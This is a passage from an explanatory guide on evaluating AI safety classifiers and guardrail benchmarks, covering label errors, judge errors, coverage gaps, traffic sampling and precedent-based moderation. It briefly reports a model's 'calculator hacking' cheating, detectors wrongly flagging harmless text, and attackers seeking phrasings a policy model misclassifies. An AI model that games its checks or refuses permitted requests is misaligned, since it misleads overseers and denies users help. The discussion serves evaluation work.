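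Safety experts also labelled every conversation, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. Only the experts chose "unsafe" for 30% of conversations, and only the crowd did for 4%. Random carelessness would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided difference, because each crowd label is the majority view of 104 people. The experts may have known the rules better, since they write the guidelines for raters, or they may have been stricter than the public. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from errors and poor task design.

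Later projects have made such disagreement easier to record. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for annotators' demographics and uses DICES as an example.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, went further and gave unsettled cases their own label. They labelled 2,166 image-text pairs under rules drawn from the policies of platforms such as YouTube and Reddit, and called a case "underdetermined" if missing information about its audience or purpose could change the outcome. They deliberately included such cases, 1,248 in all, so the proportion doesn't show how common they are in real traffic.

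The best of ten models reached an average F1 of 64.5% when asked whether a case could be decided at all, compared with 88.9% for human experts. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 58.6% and GPT-5.4 reached 51.7%. A dataset with only two labels cannot measure this weakness. In the example of the doctor's instruction, the pharmacy might want its chatbot to ask what the prescription sticker says, but the chatbot would get no credit for asking on a test that accepts only "violation" or "allowed".

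### Finding suspect labels by machine

Having experts recheck every label is expensive, so builders use programs to decide where to look first. Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang described one widely used method in *Confident Learning* (2021). With two labels, it works as follows:

1. Divide the dataset into, say, five parts. Train a classifier on four and have it predict the fifth, then repeat until every example has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it.
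2. For each label, take the examples that carry it and average the probability the classifier gives to that label. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Mark an example as suspect if the probability of the opposite label reaches that label's threshold. If both labels reach their thresholds, the more probable one counts.
4. Use the counts to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong.
5. Rank the suspects, then remove the worst or send them to people for review.

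Suppose the pharmacy's thresholds are 0.70 for "violation" and 0.90 for "allowed". The mother's question and the nine-tablet question are both labeled "violation", but the classifier predicts "allowed" for both. It gives the mother's question a probability of 0.95, which is above the 0.90 threshold, so that label is suspect. It gives the nine-tablet question a probability of 0.80, which is too low for the method to count the prediction as confident, so the example is considered hard and keeps its label.

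For the fourth step, suppose 300 examples carry the label "violation". The classifier confidently predicts "violation" for 200 of them and "allowed" for 10, and makes no confident prediction for the other 90. Applying the rate of 10 in 210 to all 300 gives an estimate of about 14 wrong labels.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends on the correct label and not on the particular text, which is often doubtful for safety data. *Protect* (2025) describes the labels in many public safety datasets as noisy and keyword-based, and such labels are wrong mainly on particular kinds of text, such as allowed requests with alarming words. A classifier trained on enough of these errors learns to repeat them, so it confidently predicts the wrong labels. Confident learning is therefore better at finding occasional labeling errors than systematic ones.

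*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that large language models find label errors with high precision, and gives examples from film and product reviews. However, the text of a film review usually makes clear whether the reviewer liked the film, while a safety label also depends on a policy that the model may not have seen.

Repeated sampling may also help tell hard examples from wrong labels. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) had a guardrail model classify each WildGuardMix training example four times. The model was correct all four times on 85% of the examples. They treated examples with two or three correct answers as difficult, to separate them from annotation noise. Further training with extra copies of the difficult examples improved performance by about 0.5%.

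A model that fails every time may have a consistent blind spot, so repeated failure doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Dataset cartography has the same problem with its hard-to-learn examples. These methods are most useful for choosing which examples people should review. On a large set of online comments, Zhu and colleagues estimate that their method could find the same number of missed toxic comments with about 90% less human effort.

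### Blind review by experts

To review its 1,000 examples, the pharmacy could take the 49 apparent failures, add 100 examples chosen at random from the 951 apparent successes, and shuffle them. Two experts would then review each example separately, seeing the policy and the request but not the old label or the model's answer. They would choose "violation", "allowed" or "the policy does not settle this" and cite the clause they relied on. A third expert would examine their disagreements and send any that the policy cannot resolve to whoever maintains it.

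Reviewers should not see the earlier answers because they may go along with a confident verdict. Including successes keeps reviewers from assuming that every example is disputed, and it can uncover wrong labels that the model agreed with. But even if none of the 100 sampled successes has a wrong label, the true rate among all successes could still be as high as 3%, or about 28 more errors.

Existing reviews of safety data often lack some of these safeguards. In *RuleSafe-VL*, experts could see the models' provisional labels, although they had to base their decisions on the policy and the evidence. Lu and colleagues did look for shared errors by auditing 300 cases on which all the models agreed. This check is valuable because models can agree on a wrong label.

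*HaloGuard 1.0* reviews its guardrail model's remaining failures and concludes that most of the apparent missed violations are label errors in the benchmarks. The earlier arithmetic shows that this is plausible for an accurate model, but developers have an interest in excusing their own product's failures.

Reviewing only a model's failures can raise its score but not lower it. If a model is right on 90% of the pharmacy's examples, a flawless review of its failures would raise its score from 87.6% to 90.3%, slightly above the true figure. If the reviewers also wrongly excused a fifth of the 97 real failures, the score would reach 92.2%, so leniency is a greater danger than reviewing only the failures.

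### When the judge is wrong

The automatic judge that scores replies in tests of chat models is another source of false failures. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to 10 of 1,000 requests. The judge flags nine of them, but it also flags 2% of the 990 safe replies, or about 20. The reported failure rate is then 2.9% instead of 1%, and about two thirds of the apparent failures are safe replies.

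A judge's mistakes can look exactly like difficulty. Suppose the judge flags any reply that mentions a dose above the limit. It then counts "No, nine tablets a day can destroy your liver" as harmful, along with similar warnings from any other chatbot. The request gets a high failure rate for every model, and item response theory gives it a high difficulty. Sending the request 64 times only repeats the judge's error. The judge needs to be corrected, because nothing is wrong with the request or its label.

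If people check samples of the replies that the judge passed and those it flagged, a tester can correct the overall rate:

$$r=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Here $q$ is the reported failure rate, $s$ the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. In the example, the corrected rate $r$ is (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 1%. Small errors in $f$ matter most when real failures are rare. If the tester had estimated $f$ at 2.5% instead of 2%, the corrected rate would have been 0.4%.

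A judge's error rates on one dataset may not apply to another. *Hard or Mislabeled?* used two automatic judges to check image labels. Measured against a human annotator working blind, the judges found about two thirds of the wrong labels in one group of images and almost none in another. One of the paper's corrected figures ranges from 42% to 87%, depending on which set of images was used to estimate the judges' error rates. The pharmacy should therefore check its judge on replies from its own chatbot.

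Mo and colleagues warn that different language models can give inconsistent verdicts on borderline replies. Using judges from several companies may help with these replies, but it would not remove mistakes that all the judges make.

### Majority labels or the spread of opinion

A majority label is convenient because a chatbot has to do something with each request, and scoring requires a correct answer. But a small panel's majority can depend on who is on it. If 30% of all potential annotators consider a request a violation, three chosen at random will label it a violation 22% of the time. Majority labels also don't distinguish a vote of 104 to 0 from one of 53 to 51, and they leave out the judgments of a minority that consistently sees a harm others miss.

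How much weight to give disagreement about a label depends on the policy clause. Whether nine tablets exceed the packet's limit of six is a matter of fact, so the opinions of people who haven't read the packet don't change the answer. A rule against "degrading" content is partly about how people react to the content, so recording only a single label discards some of the evidence.

Keeping the individual votes alongside the majority label takes little extra work and lets testers report results separately for clear and disputed examples. *RSafe* (2025) notes that WildGuardTest includes agreement scores, which make this possible. When three annotators split two to one, an annotator picked at random from the three agrees with the majority 67% of the time, so a model that scores 67% on those examples matches the majority label as often as the annotators did.

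## Whether the examples cover the edges of the policy

Suppose the pharmacy has 400 correctly labelled examples, and half of all guardrail models fail on each of them. The dataset is hard but may still leave most of the policy untested. Hard examples tend to cluster, because a builder who finds a weakness usually collects more examples like it.

Imagine that the policy has three clauses. The assistant must not:

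- help anyone take more of a medicine than its label allows
- help anyone get a prescription medicine without a prescription
- reveal another customer's purchases or prescriptions, unless that customer has agreed

A coverage table shows the number of violating and permitted examples for each policy clause, broken down by who is asking, language, format and severity of the potential harm. The counts below are invented, and the empty cells are in bold.

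| | Doses: violation | Doses: allowed | Prescriptions: violation | Prescriptions: allowed | Privacy: violation | Privacy: allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 160 | 120 | 60 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Context: ordinary customer | 150 | 100 | 60 | 38 | 15 | 5 |
| Context: parent or carer | 10 | 20 | **0** | 2 | **0** | **0** |
| Context: health professional | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** |
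| Language: English | 148 | 112 | 60 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Language: Swahili | 12 | 8 | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| Format: single question | 160 | 117 | 60 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Format: conversation | **0** | 3 | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| Severity: minor | 125 | 90 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Severity: serious | 35 | 30 | 10 | **0** | 5 | **0** |

Below the top row, 20 of the 54 cells are empty. The dataset has no requests from health professionals and almost no conversations. Only 20 examples concern privacy, so a guardrail model could get every one of them wrong and still score 95%.

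The table covers only one attribute at a time, so it doesn't show which combinations are missing. The pharmacy has examples from parents and examples in Swahili, but perhaps none from Swahili-speaking parents. There are 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144 possible combinations of attributes, with fewer than three examples for each on average. *CoEval* (2026) describes a test generator that guarantees every combination an equal share of the examples, rounded down, and reports the actual counts. For the pharmacy, that share would be two examples.

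An average score can hide large differences between policy areas. Kang and colleagues report that the guardrail model Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 83.5% on the cybersecurity rules in their policy-based dataset, but only 5.3% on the rules from the EU AI Act. Its average over the 12 areas they report is about 46%. Meta may never have trained the model to enforce the EU rules, but a company that needs them enforced would want to see the score for those rules separately.

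### What a clean cell proves

If a chatbot fails on a share $p$ of the requests in a cell, the chance that it passes $n$ unrelated examples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well for about 30 examples or more.

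| Examples, all passed | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the chatbot passes ten examples out of ten, it could still fail on a quarter of such requests. Lowering this upper limit on the failure rate to 1% takes about 300 examples without a failure, and one failure among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%. Near-duplicates don't count towards the total.

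Some published datasets have only a few examples of a given kind of abuse against a given target. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) labels 2,000 posts by the kind of abuse and its target. Eight of the posts discriminate by gender, three express hate about physical appearance and one expresses hate about social class. A model that classified all three posts about appearance correctly could still fail on 63% of similar posts.

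The pharmacy would need 43,200 examples to have 300 for each of the 144 combinations, which is more than it can collect. It could instead collect 300 for each combination where a failure might kill someone and ten for each of the others. Ten are enough to detect frequent failures, since a chatbot that fails on half of the requests in a combination would pass all ten only about once in a thousand tries.

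### How to find the edge cases

A builder can start by splitting each clause into its conditions and exceptions. Lu and colleagues split platform policies this way into 93 small rules. Some concern what a post shows, some the setting in which people see it and some its purpose. They also recorded 92 relations between rules. For example, an exception for news reporting may override a ban. Another rule may apply only if a condition is met first, such as a ban on violent images that applies only to people who share them to celebrate the violence.

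The next step is to take one clear example and change a single condition at a time. Starting from "Can I take nine tablets a day if I spread them out?", the pharmacy might get these:

| Condition changed | New request | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "What would nine tablets a day do to someone?" | Allowed |
| Timing | "I took nine tablets yesterday, what should I do?" | Allowed |
| Person | "Can my mother take nine tablets a day?" | Violation |
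| Product | "Can I take nine of your vitamin gummies a day?" | Unsettled |

The mother's case tests whether a harmless change alters the verdict. The vitamin gummies case shows a gap in the policy, which does not specify whether vitamins are medicines.

For a clause with five yes-or-no conditions, this method needs six examples instead of the 32 that would cover every combination. But it misses faults that appear only when two conditions change together. Suppose the policy has an exception for doses that a doctor has prescribed, and a customer writes, "My doctor has put me on nine a day, can my daughter have the same?" The exception covers the customer but not the daughter. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that some of the examples should test such cases. The best of their ten models reached an F1 of 69.3% at recognising which rules a case met, but only 64.8% at working out how rules related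 to one another. Human experts scored 91.2% and 86.7%.

Appeals and disputes between reviewers supply edge cases that nobody writing examples would think of. But appeals mostly reveal wrongful refusals, because customers may complain when a harmless question is refused but have no reason to complain when they get forbidden advice. The pharmacy would have to look for missed violations elsewhere, such as in reports from its own pharmacists.

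Interviews can also help find edge cases. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 staff members of organisations that deal with online hate to develop *HateCheck*, a test of hate speech detectors. Several complained that detectors flag people who quote abuse to condemn it. From the interviews and earlier research, the team listed 59 abilities that a detector might need and kept 29. For each one they wrote a functional test, which is a set of cases that checks one behaviour. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful text, and 11 contain harmless text that resembles it.

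The results, from models of that time, show the percentage of cases each detector got right:

| Functional test | Correct label | BERT classifier | Google's Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 87.2% | 100.0% | 4.5% |
| Hate expressed through a negation | Hateful | 85.0% | 96.4% | 2.9% |
| Harmless negations, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | Not hateful | 12.8% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
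| Criticism that quotes hate | Not hateful | 26.6% | 15.6% | 79.8% |

The BERT classifier misread seven out of eight harmless negations, a weakness that its macro F1 (the plain average of the F1 for each label) of 70.8% on ordinary test data did not reveal. SiftNinja scored 96.2% on the same cases only because it flagged hardly anything. Each detector would have looked good on a test of only one side of the policy line, BERT on violations and SiftNinja on harmless text.

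Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a functional test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness, and they recommend using the tests alongside real-world data. They also left disputed questions out of HateCheck, such as whether a joke is hateful, so it covers many kinds of clear case but few borderline ones. Its 3,728 cases are also less varied than a reader might expect from their number, since most come from templates with the name of a group swapped in.

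Filling the language rows of a coverage table takes more than translation. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages, but it drops the two tests on reclaimed slurs and on harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. The spelling tests needed new designs for Arabic and Mandarin.

### Three policy-based test sets from 2026

Most older datasets give each text one label under one fixed policy. Three sets from 2026 relax that assumption in different ways.

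Dong and colleagues' dataset, from March, has two parts. In the first, a model has to name every violation in each of 1,400 posts. Of the 980 posts that break a rule, 81% break two or more, partly because a language model created them by merging simpler texts. Three language models labelled each post, and 30% of the posts count as difficult because all three disagreed and a human expert had to decide. This difficulty label is only a rough guide to whether other models will fail.

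Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79% when Dong and colleagues pooled all the labels but 54% when they averaged over the 12 kinds of violation. Insults have 575 examples and drug abuse has 34, so insults affect the pooled score far more, but the two count equally in the average. Frequent violations can therefore raise a pooled score, just as the pharmacy's dosage questions can.

The second part applies four sets of rules to the same 2,000 posts. GPT-4.1's precision was 72% under the rules for shopping reviews, which forbid insults, and 51% under the rules for live chat about video games, which permit most insults. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model reacts to how toxic a post sounds instead of following the rule. They may be right, but the drop in precision is weak evidence for this, because their counts imply that fewer posts break the gaming rules, and precision falls when violations are rarer.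 If 40% of posts broke the shopping rules and 22% broke the gaming rules, a model with the same recall and false positive rate under both would drop from 72% precision to 52%.

In Lu and colleagues' set of images with text, from May, many cases lack context that could change the verdict. They first ask whether a case can be decided, then supply the context, such as an audience of children or a medical purpose, and ask for a verdict. The best model got every version of a case right 35.4% of the time, compared with 84.2% for human experts, who were scored by the same strict rule. One guardrail model, LLaVAGuard-7B, was the best at recognising forbidden content but the worst at relating rules to one another, so a model can be good at spotting dangerous material without being good at applying exceptions.

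*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) keeps the image fixed and changes the policy. Its 28 policies combine seven kinds of risk with settings such as a children's site, a newsroom and a medical reference work. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows nudity and whether the context is medical. A program then applied each policy to those facts to produce the labels. For example, the medical policy allows anatomical nudity that the family policy blocks.

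The resulting test pairs 265 images with various policies to make 2,000 items. Its main score uses matched pairs, giving credit only when a model judges the same image correctly under both a policy that blocks it and one that allows it. GuardReasoner-VL-3B has an F1 of 59.2% but a paired score of 3.2%, so it hardly ever changes its verdict correctly when the policy changes. Song and colleagues' own 7B model had a paired score of 72.1%, compared with 50.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best model they didn't build.

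Their model was trained on this kind of pair, so its lead is unsurprising. Its F1 also falls from 86.8% on policies like those in its training to 67.0% on new ones. The 2,000 items come from 265 images, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests, and an error in the recorded facts about one image can spoil its labels under several policies. The items are also spread unevenly across topics. In the half of the test with familiar policies, 386 concern nudity and 37 concern brands and copyright.

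### Real traffic or constructed cases

Every dataset so far in this section contains a mixture that its builders chose, so the pharmacy can't use its scores to estimate how many customers will get a bad answer. For that, it needs a random sample of real messages. Scores on the two kinds of data may differ widely. *HateDay* (2024) presents 240,000 labelled tweets that represent one day on Twitter in eight languages and four countries. Hate speech detectors did far worse on them than on standard academic datasets, especially in non-European languages, partly because hate on Twitter often had different targets from the hate in those datasets.

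The best evidence for traffic samples comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the rate of bad replies, as counted by a grader model, to forecast how the model would behave after release. For comparison, they also tried hard prompts that earlier models had handled badly, much like those in Production Benchmarks.

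For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the traffic sample correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The hard prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This comparison covers at most a few dozen cases. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were only about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, since many rates barely changed. The worst forecast was for a form of cheating that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, such as tools that behaved differently.

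Traffic samples are weakest where violations are rare. At the 0.04% rate that OpenAI once found for self-harm, finding 300 such prompts takes a random sample of about 750,000. Rare replies pose the same problem. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that, for most of the faults studied in models that write code, direct sampling found no failures with the same number of labelled outputs as the new method. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, save effort by repeatedly shifting it towards half-written replies that seem likely to end in failure. Such methods can estimate how often a model produces a rare reply, but not how often customers will send the request that leads to it.

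Constructed cases find these faults with little effort. A tester can write 300 requests for a lethal dose in a week, even if real customers send one a month. But a 20% failure rate on those requests would not show how many customers are in danger. Williams and colleagues do not claim to replace such tests, which they consider crucial for rare and severe risks. The pharmacy needs real traffic to estimate the chatbot's overall failure rate and constructed cases to find out how it responds to the worst requests.

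### Joining the two by weighting

Weighting can turn results from separate cells into one overall rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) divides requests and their replies into groups, each with a share of the total $w_k$ and a failure rate $\theta_k$. The overall failure rate is then

$$\theta=\sum_k w_k\theta_k$$

With invented figures for the pharmacy:

| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Contribution |
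|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 96% | 0.2% | 0.192% |
| Questions near the dose limit | 3.9% | 5% | 0.195% |
| Requests for a lethal dose | 0.1% | 20% | 0.020% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.407% |

A test with equal numbers of each kind would report a failure rate of 8.4%, about 20 times too high.

The calculation needs accurate shares, which can only come from traffic. If the pharmacy estimated the 0.1% from two messages in a sample of 2,000, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.36%. A new chatbot has no traffic of its own, but public collections of conversations may help. Williams and colleagues used one such collection, WildChat, and got weaker but still informative forecasts.

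The examples in each group must also resemble the real messages in that group. If the builder kept only the hardest questions near the dose limit, and the chatbot failed on 40% of those instead of 5%, the estimate would rise from 0.41% to 1.77% even though the chatbot hadn't changed. The automatic judge's error rate may also differ between groups, which can distort the estimate, so the pharmacy has to check the judge separately in each group.

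If a cell is empty, the overall failure rate can only be given as a range. Suppose health professionals send 2% of the messages and the dataset contains none of theirs. Even if the other 98% fail at the rate in the table, the overall rate could be anything from 0.4% to 2.4%.

The soundest approach is to draw the examples from real traffic at known rates. The pharmacy could have a rough classifier sort 100,000 messages into 96,000 ordinary ones, 3,900 near the limit and 100 about lethal doses. The pharmacy would then label 300 from each of the two larger groups and all 100 from the smallest. Each labeled example would represent 320 messages in the ordinary group, 13 in the group near the limit and one in the group about lethal doses. Sorting mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because every message still had a known chance of selection. Invented requests can't be weighted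 this way because nobody knows how many real messages each one represents.

Developers with several past releases can also use a new model's scores on hard prompts to predict its failure rates after release. Williams and colleagues fitted a line between earlier models' scores and failure rates, then used it to predict rates for GPT-5.4. The traffic simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories of forbidden content, but the converted scores were at least as accurate in the other three.

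Even a perfectly accurate overall failure rate gives little weight to rare disasters. Requests for a lethal dose account for only a twentieth of the pharmacy's 0.41% failure rate, and if the chatbot answered every one, it would still fail on less than 0.5% of messages. The pharmacy should therefore report the 20% failure rate on those requests next to the overall figure.

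## Whether to judge examples by their resemblance to past violations

Once the pharmacy's chatbot has been running for a year, the staff will have a record of, say, 500 real violations. They could use it to decide what counts as a violation, by flagging new messages that resemble recorded ones. They could also use it to decide what counts as a good test example, by choosing requests that resemble past incidents. The two uses need to be judged separately, because a record may be a poor definition of a violation and still be a good source of tests.

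### Fingerprints, learned patterns and written rules

The narrowest kind of resemblance is a fingerprint match. A program turns each recorded item into a short code, called a hash, and checks whether a new item has the same code. With an exact hash, changing one character produces a completely different code, so "Can I take 9 tablets a day?" doesn't match "Can I take nine tablets a day?" A perceptual hash, meant for images, changes only slightly when someone crops or compresses a picture, so it can also find altered copies.

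Fingerprints require almost no judgement about new content, because a person has already judged the same item. They work well for material that breaks the rules whoever posts it, such as known images of child sexual abuse. They are of little use to the pharmacy, whose customers word their questions in many different ways.

A trained classifier infers the policy from labelled examples, so it can recognise violations that nobody has recorded. A model that reads the policy doesn't need a record of past violations. If the pharmacy added an exception for prescribed doses, it would have to delete outdated fingerprints, or relabel examples and retrain a classifier. With a model that reads the policy, it would only have to add a sentence to the policy.

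Even so, OpenAI conceded in October 2025 that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. This is probably because examples contain details that the policy leaves out, such as how people phrase their requests. The pharmacy has only 500 violations, far too few to count on this advantage.

The policy-reading approach also relies on past decisions. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, its internal policy-reading model, by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. OpenAI's guide also recommends putting short labelled examples in a policy, and these are decided cases too. For biology and self-harm, the company uses small trained classifiers to find relevant content and then has Safety Reasoner judge it.

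### Looking up precedents

The best evidence for judging examples by resemblance comes from systems that look up similar past decisions, or precedents. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, using about 10,000 real and AI-generated images labelled under 11 policies, from hate to spam. Their main experiment used only 16 training images per policy.

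For each training image, a model wrote a caption, decided whether the image broke the policy and gave a reason. If the decision matched the human label, the image, caption, label, reason and policy entered a database as a precedent. If it didn't, the model criticised its own caption, rewrote it and decided again, and the example entered the database only if the new decision matched the label. To classify a new image, the system finds the most similar precedent and shows the model that precedent's policy and reason. For comparison, Yang and colleagues gave the same models the definitions of all 11 policies without any precedents.

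| Model | F1 with all definitions | F1 with precedents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.4% | 72.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.9% | 69.1% |
| LLaVA | 55.2% | 61.3% |

GPT-4o improved most on policies about things people don't usually call unsafe. Its F1 rose from 27.3% to 74.3% on public and personal health and from 29.0% to 65.9% on spam, but fell slightly on sexual content, from 78.7% to 76.8%. Presumably it could already recognize sexual content but needed examples to learn the policy's definition of spam.

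The method also adapted better to new policies. Yang and colleagues trained models on ten policies and then gave them 16 images for an eleventh. On the new policy, a version of LLaVA trained to use precedents averaged an F1 of 65.9%, compared with 49.2% for LlavaGuard, a model trained on fixed policies. The precedent-based model caught 65% of violations, compared with 36% for LlavaGuard.

Part of the benefit of precedents has little to do with resemblance, because each one comes with its policy and so shows the model which of the 11 policies is relevant. When Yang and colleagues tested one policy at a time, GPT-4o's gain from precedents shrank from 14.2 points to 5.9, and LLaVA's from 6.1 to 1.5. More than half of the improvement seems to come from finding the right policy. The pharmacy has only three clauses, so it has less to gain from help finding the right one.

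A poorly matched precedent can also mislead the model. In a separate comparison, LLaVA's F1 rose by 11.2 points when the model always used the closest precedent, and by 17.0 points when it used that precedent only if its similarity was at least 0.8.

### Written rules with and without precedents

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, had two models, Jev and Laya, decide which of a Reddit community's rules a comment broke, if any. Both models choose an answer from a list instead of writing text. The models received written rules, precedents (the five most similar past decisions from the same community), or both.

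In the six largest communities, Jev chose the right answer for 52.7% of comments with the written rules alone and 65.1% with both rules and precedents. This comparison is fair because Jev chose from the full list of rules in both conditions. With precedents alone, Jev scored 72.5%, but it chose from a shorter list, made up of the rules that the similar comments had broken and "no rules broken". The higher score therefore doesn't show that including the written rules made Jev less accurate.

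| Test, with the full list of rules | Jev: rules | Jev: rules and precedents | Laya: rules | Laya: rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six largest Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Wider Reddit test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Precedents helped Jev every time, but on Reddit their effect on Laya was small or negative. Whether they are worth adding therefore depends on the model, and the pharmacy would have to test them on its own model.

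On the Facebook test, Mazzoni and Failla also removed the written rules and replaced the name of each policy category with a meaningless code. Jev still chose the right answer for 52.5% of posts, so the past decisions alone contained a lot of information about the policy. But it identified the right category for only 40.7% of violations, compared with 54.3% when it had both rules and precedents.

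### The case for following past decisions

One argument for using resemblance is consistency. A chatbot that answers one customer and refuses another who asks the same thing looks arbitrary, and looking up past decisions makes it easier to treat like cases alike. But a system can also be consistently wrong. If the pharmacy's staff spent a year flagging every mention of an overdose, their record would lead the system to flag the mother whose son needs help. Mazzoni and Failla warn that precedents may reproduce past inconsistency or bias. A visible precedent is at least easier to find and correct than an error learned by a trained classifier.

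Precedents can also explain a decision. A customer can understand "we refused a similar request to go above the limit" more easily than a score of 0.83, and can argue that her case is different. But the system may have chosen that precedent for reasons irrelevant to the policy. "Can I take six tablets a day if I spread them out?" differs from the nine-tablet question by only one word, but the policy allows it. Drawing on legal theory, Mazzoni and Failla note that the hard part is deciding which features make two cases relevantly similar.

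The choice of features to compare can make a large difference to accuracy. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) describes a system that the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu developed to classify posts by a vote of similar past cases. On 2,000 posts, half of them safe, precision and recall were between 65% and 69% when the system compared raw posts, and between 85% and 88% when it compared structured summaries of each post's topic, main claim, way of expressing that claim and most suspicious phrases.

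A third argument is that decided cases give meaning to vague words. The pharmacy's assistant must not "help" anyone exceed the limit, but it is unclear whether explaining how quickly a tablet dissolves counts as help. A dozen past decisions could settle that better than a definition. Once the answer is clear, it would be fairer to customers and staff to write it into the policy. Not every answer will fit, since OpenAI's guide suggests that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, so the pharmacy could put common cases in the policy and keep the rest in a searchable record.

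### The case against

The most serious problem is selection bias, because the record contains only the violations that someone caught. Suppose customers sent 1,000 violating messages last year, 500 blunt ones with alarming words and 500 subtle ones without. The staff caught 90% of the blunt violations and 10% of the subtle ones, so the record contains 450 blunt violations and 50 subtle ones. A new classifier that catches 95% of blunt violations and 20% of subtle ones would catch 87.5% of the violations on record but only 57.5% of all 1,000.

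If the pharmacy then adds only what the classifier catches, the record will remain skewed. Research datasets can have the same problem. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) covers five collections of abusive posts. Four of them relied on keyword searches or word lists, which limit the kinds of abuse a collection can contain.

The remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged messages, which takes a lot of work. If the pharmacy received 100,000 messages last year, reviewing 2,000 of the unflagged ones would turn up only about ten of the 500 missed violations.

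Rules also change, and a record of old decisions can preserve an abandoned policy. Lu, Li and colleagues studied such a change using 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, labelled with four levels of risk. To classify a post, their system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000, and those that are similar enough vote on the label. The new policy altered the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. After the researchers updated the library, the system's average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, while a model fine-tuned under the old policy fell from 77.2% to 65.1%.

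This comparison favours the library, because it received the new labels and the fine-tuned model apparently didn't. If the changes were spread evenly, updating the library meant changing about 8,000 labels, and someone had to decide each one. A model that reads the policy avoids that work, but that doesn't help much if it applies the policy badly, and the one in this test averaged only about 50% precision before the change and 46% after it.

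Offenders can adapt too. Someone who learns that the chatbot refuses questions about "getting high" will use other words, and the new message may not resemble anything in the record. Regular updates can help. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that a detector trained on human labels for the first month, then repeatedly retrained on its own labels, matched one trained entirely on correct labels. A model that reads the policy has an advantage against new wording because the rule still applies, but attackers can also look for phrasings that it misclassifies.

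Finally, harmless content can resemble a violation. In *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) compared harmless and harmful training examples using a model's internal features, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The harmless examples closest to the harmful ones were often lists or maths questions. Training a chat model on them weakened its safety more than training on random harmless examples did. The closeness therefore reflected the effect of training on those examples, but having that effect doesn't make a maths question a policy violation.

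A moderation system may measure similarity differently, so we can't infer from this result how often it would wrongly flag harmless messages. Storing allowed requests alongside violations should reduce these errors, because the mother's question could then match an earlier request for help after an overdose.

Resemblance is therefore useful evidence about how to apply a rule, but it shouldn't replace the rule. The pharmacy should judge requests by its policy and show the model a few relevant precedents, both violations and allowed requests. Lu, Li and colleagues' system refers a post to a human reviewer when no past case is similar enough. The pharmacy could do the same when its policy doesn't settle a question and there is no close precedent.

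### Random splits and splits by date

Tests based on past incidents, which programmers call regression tests, are valuable because they show whether a system still makes mistakes its developers already know about. But the pharmacy also needs to know how its guardrail model will handle next year's violations, and the answer depends on how it divides its record between training and testing.

Suppose a dangerous dare involving cough syrup spreads in June, and customers send 40 messages about it. A random split puts about 20 in the training half and 20 in the test half, so the classifier is tested on a dare it has already learned about. In real use, it would have no examples of the next dare to learn from. A split by date reproduces this situation by training on everything before, say, 1 June and testing on everything after. Removing near-duplicates doesn't solve the problem, because two differently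 worded messages can still be about the same dare.

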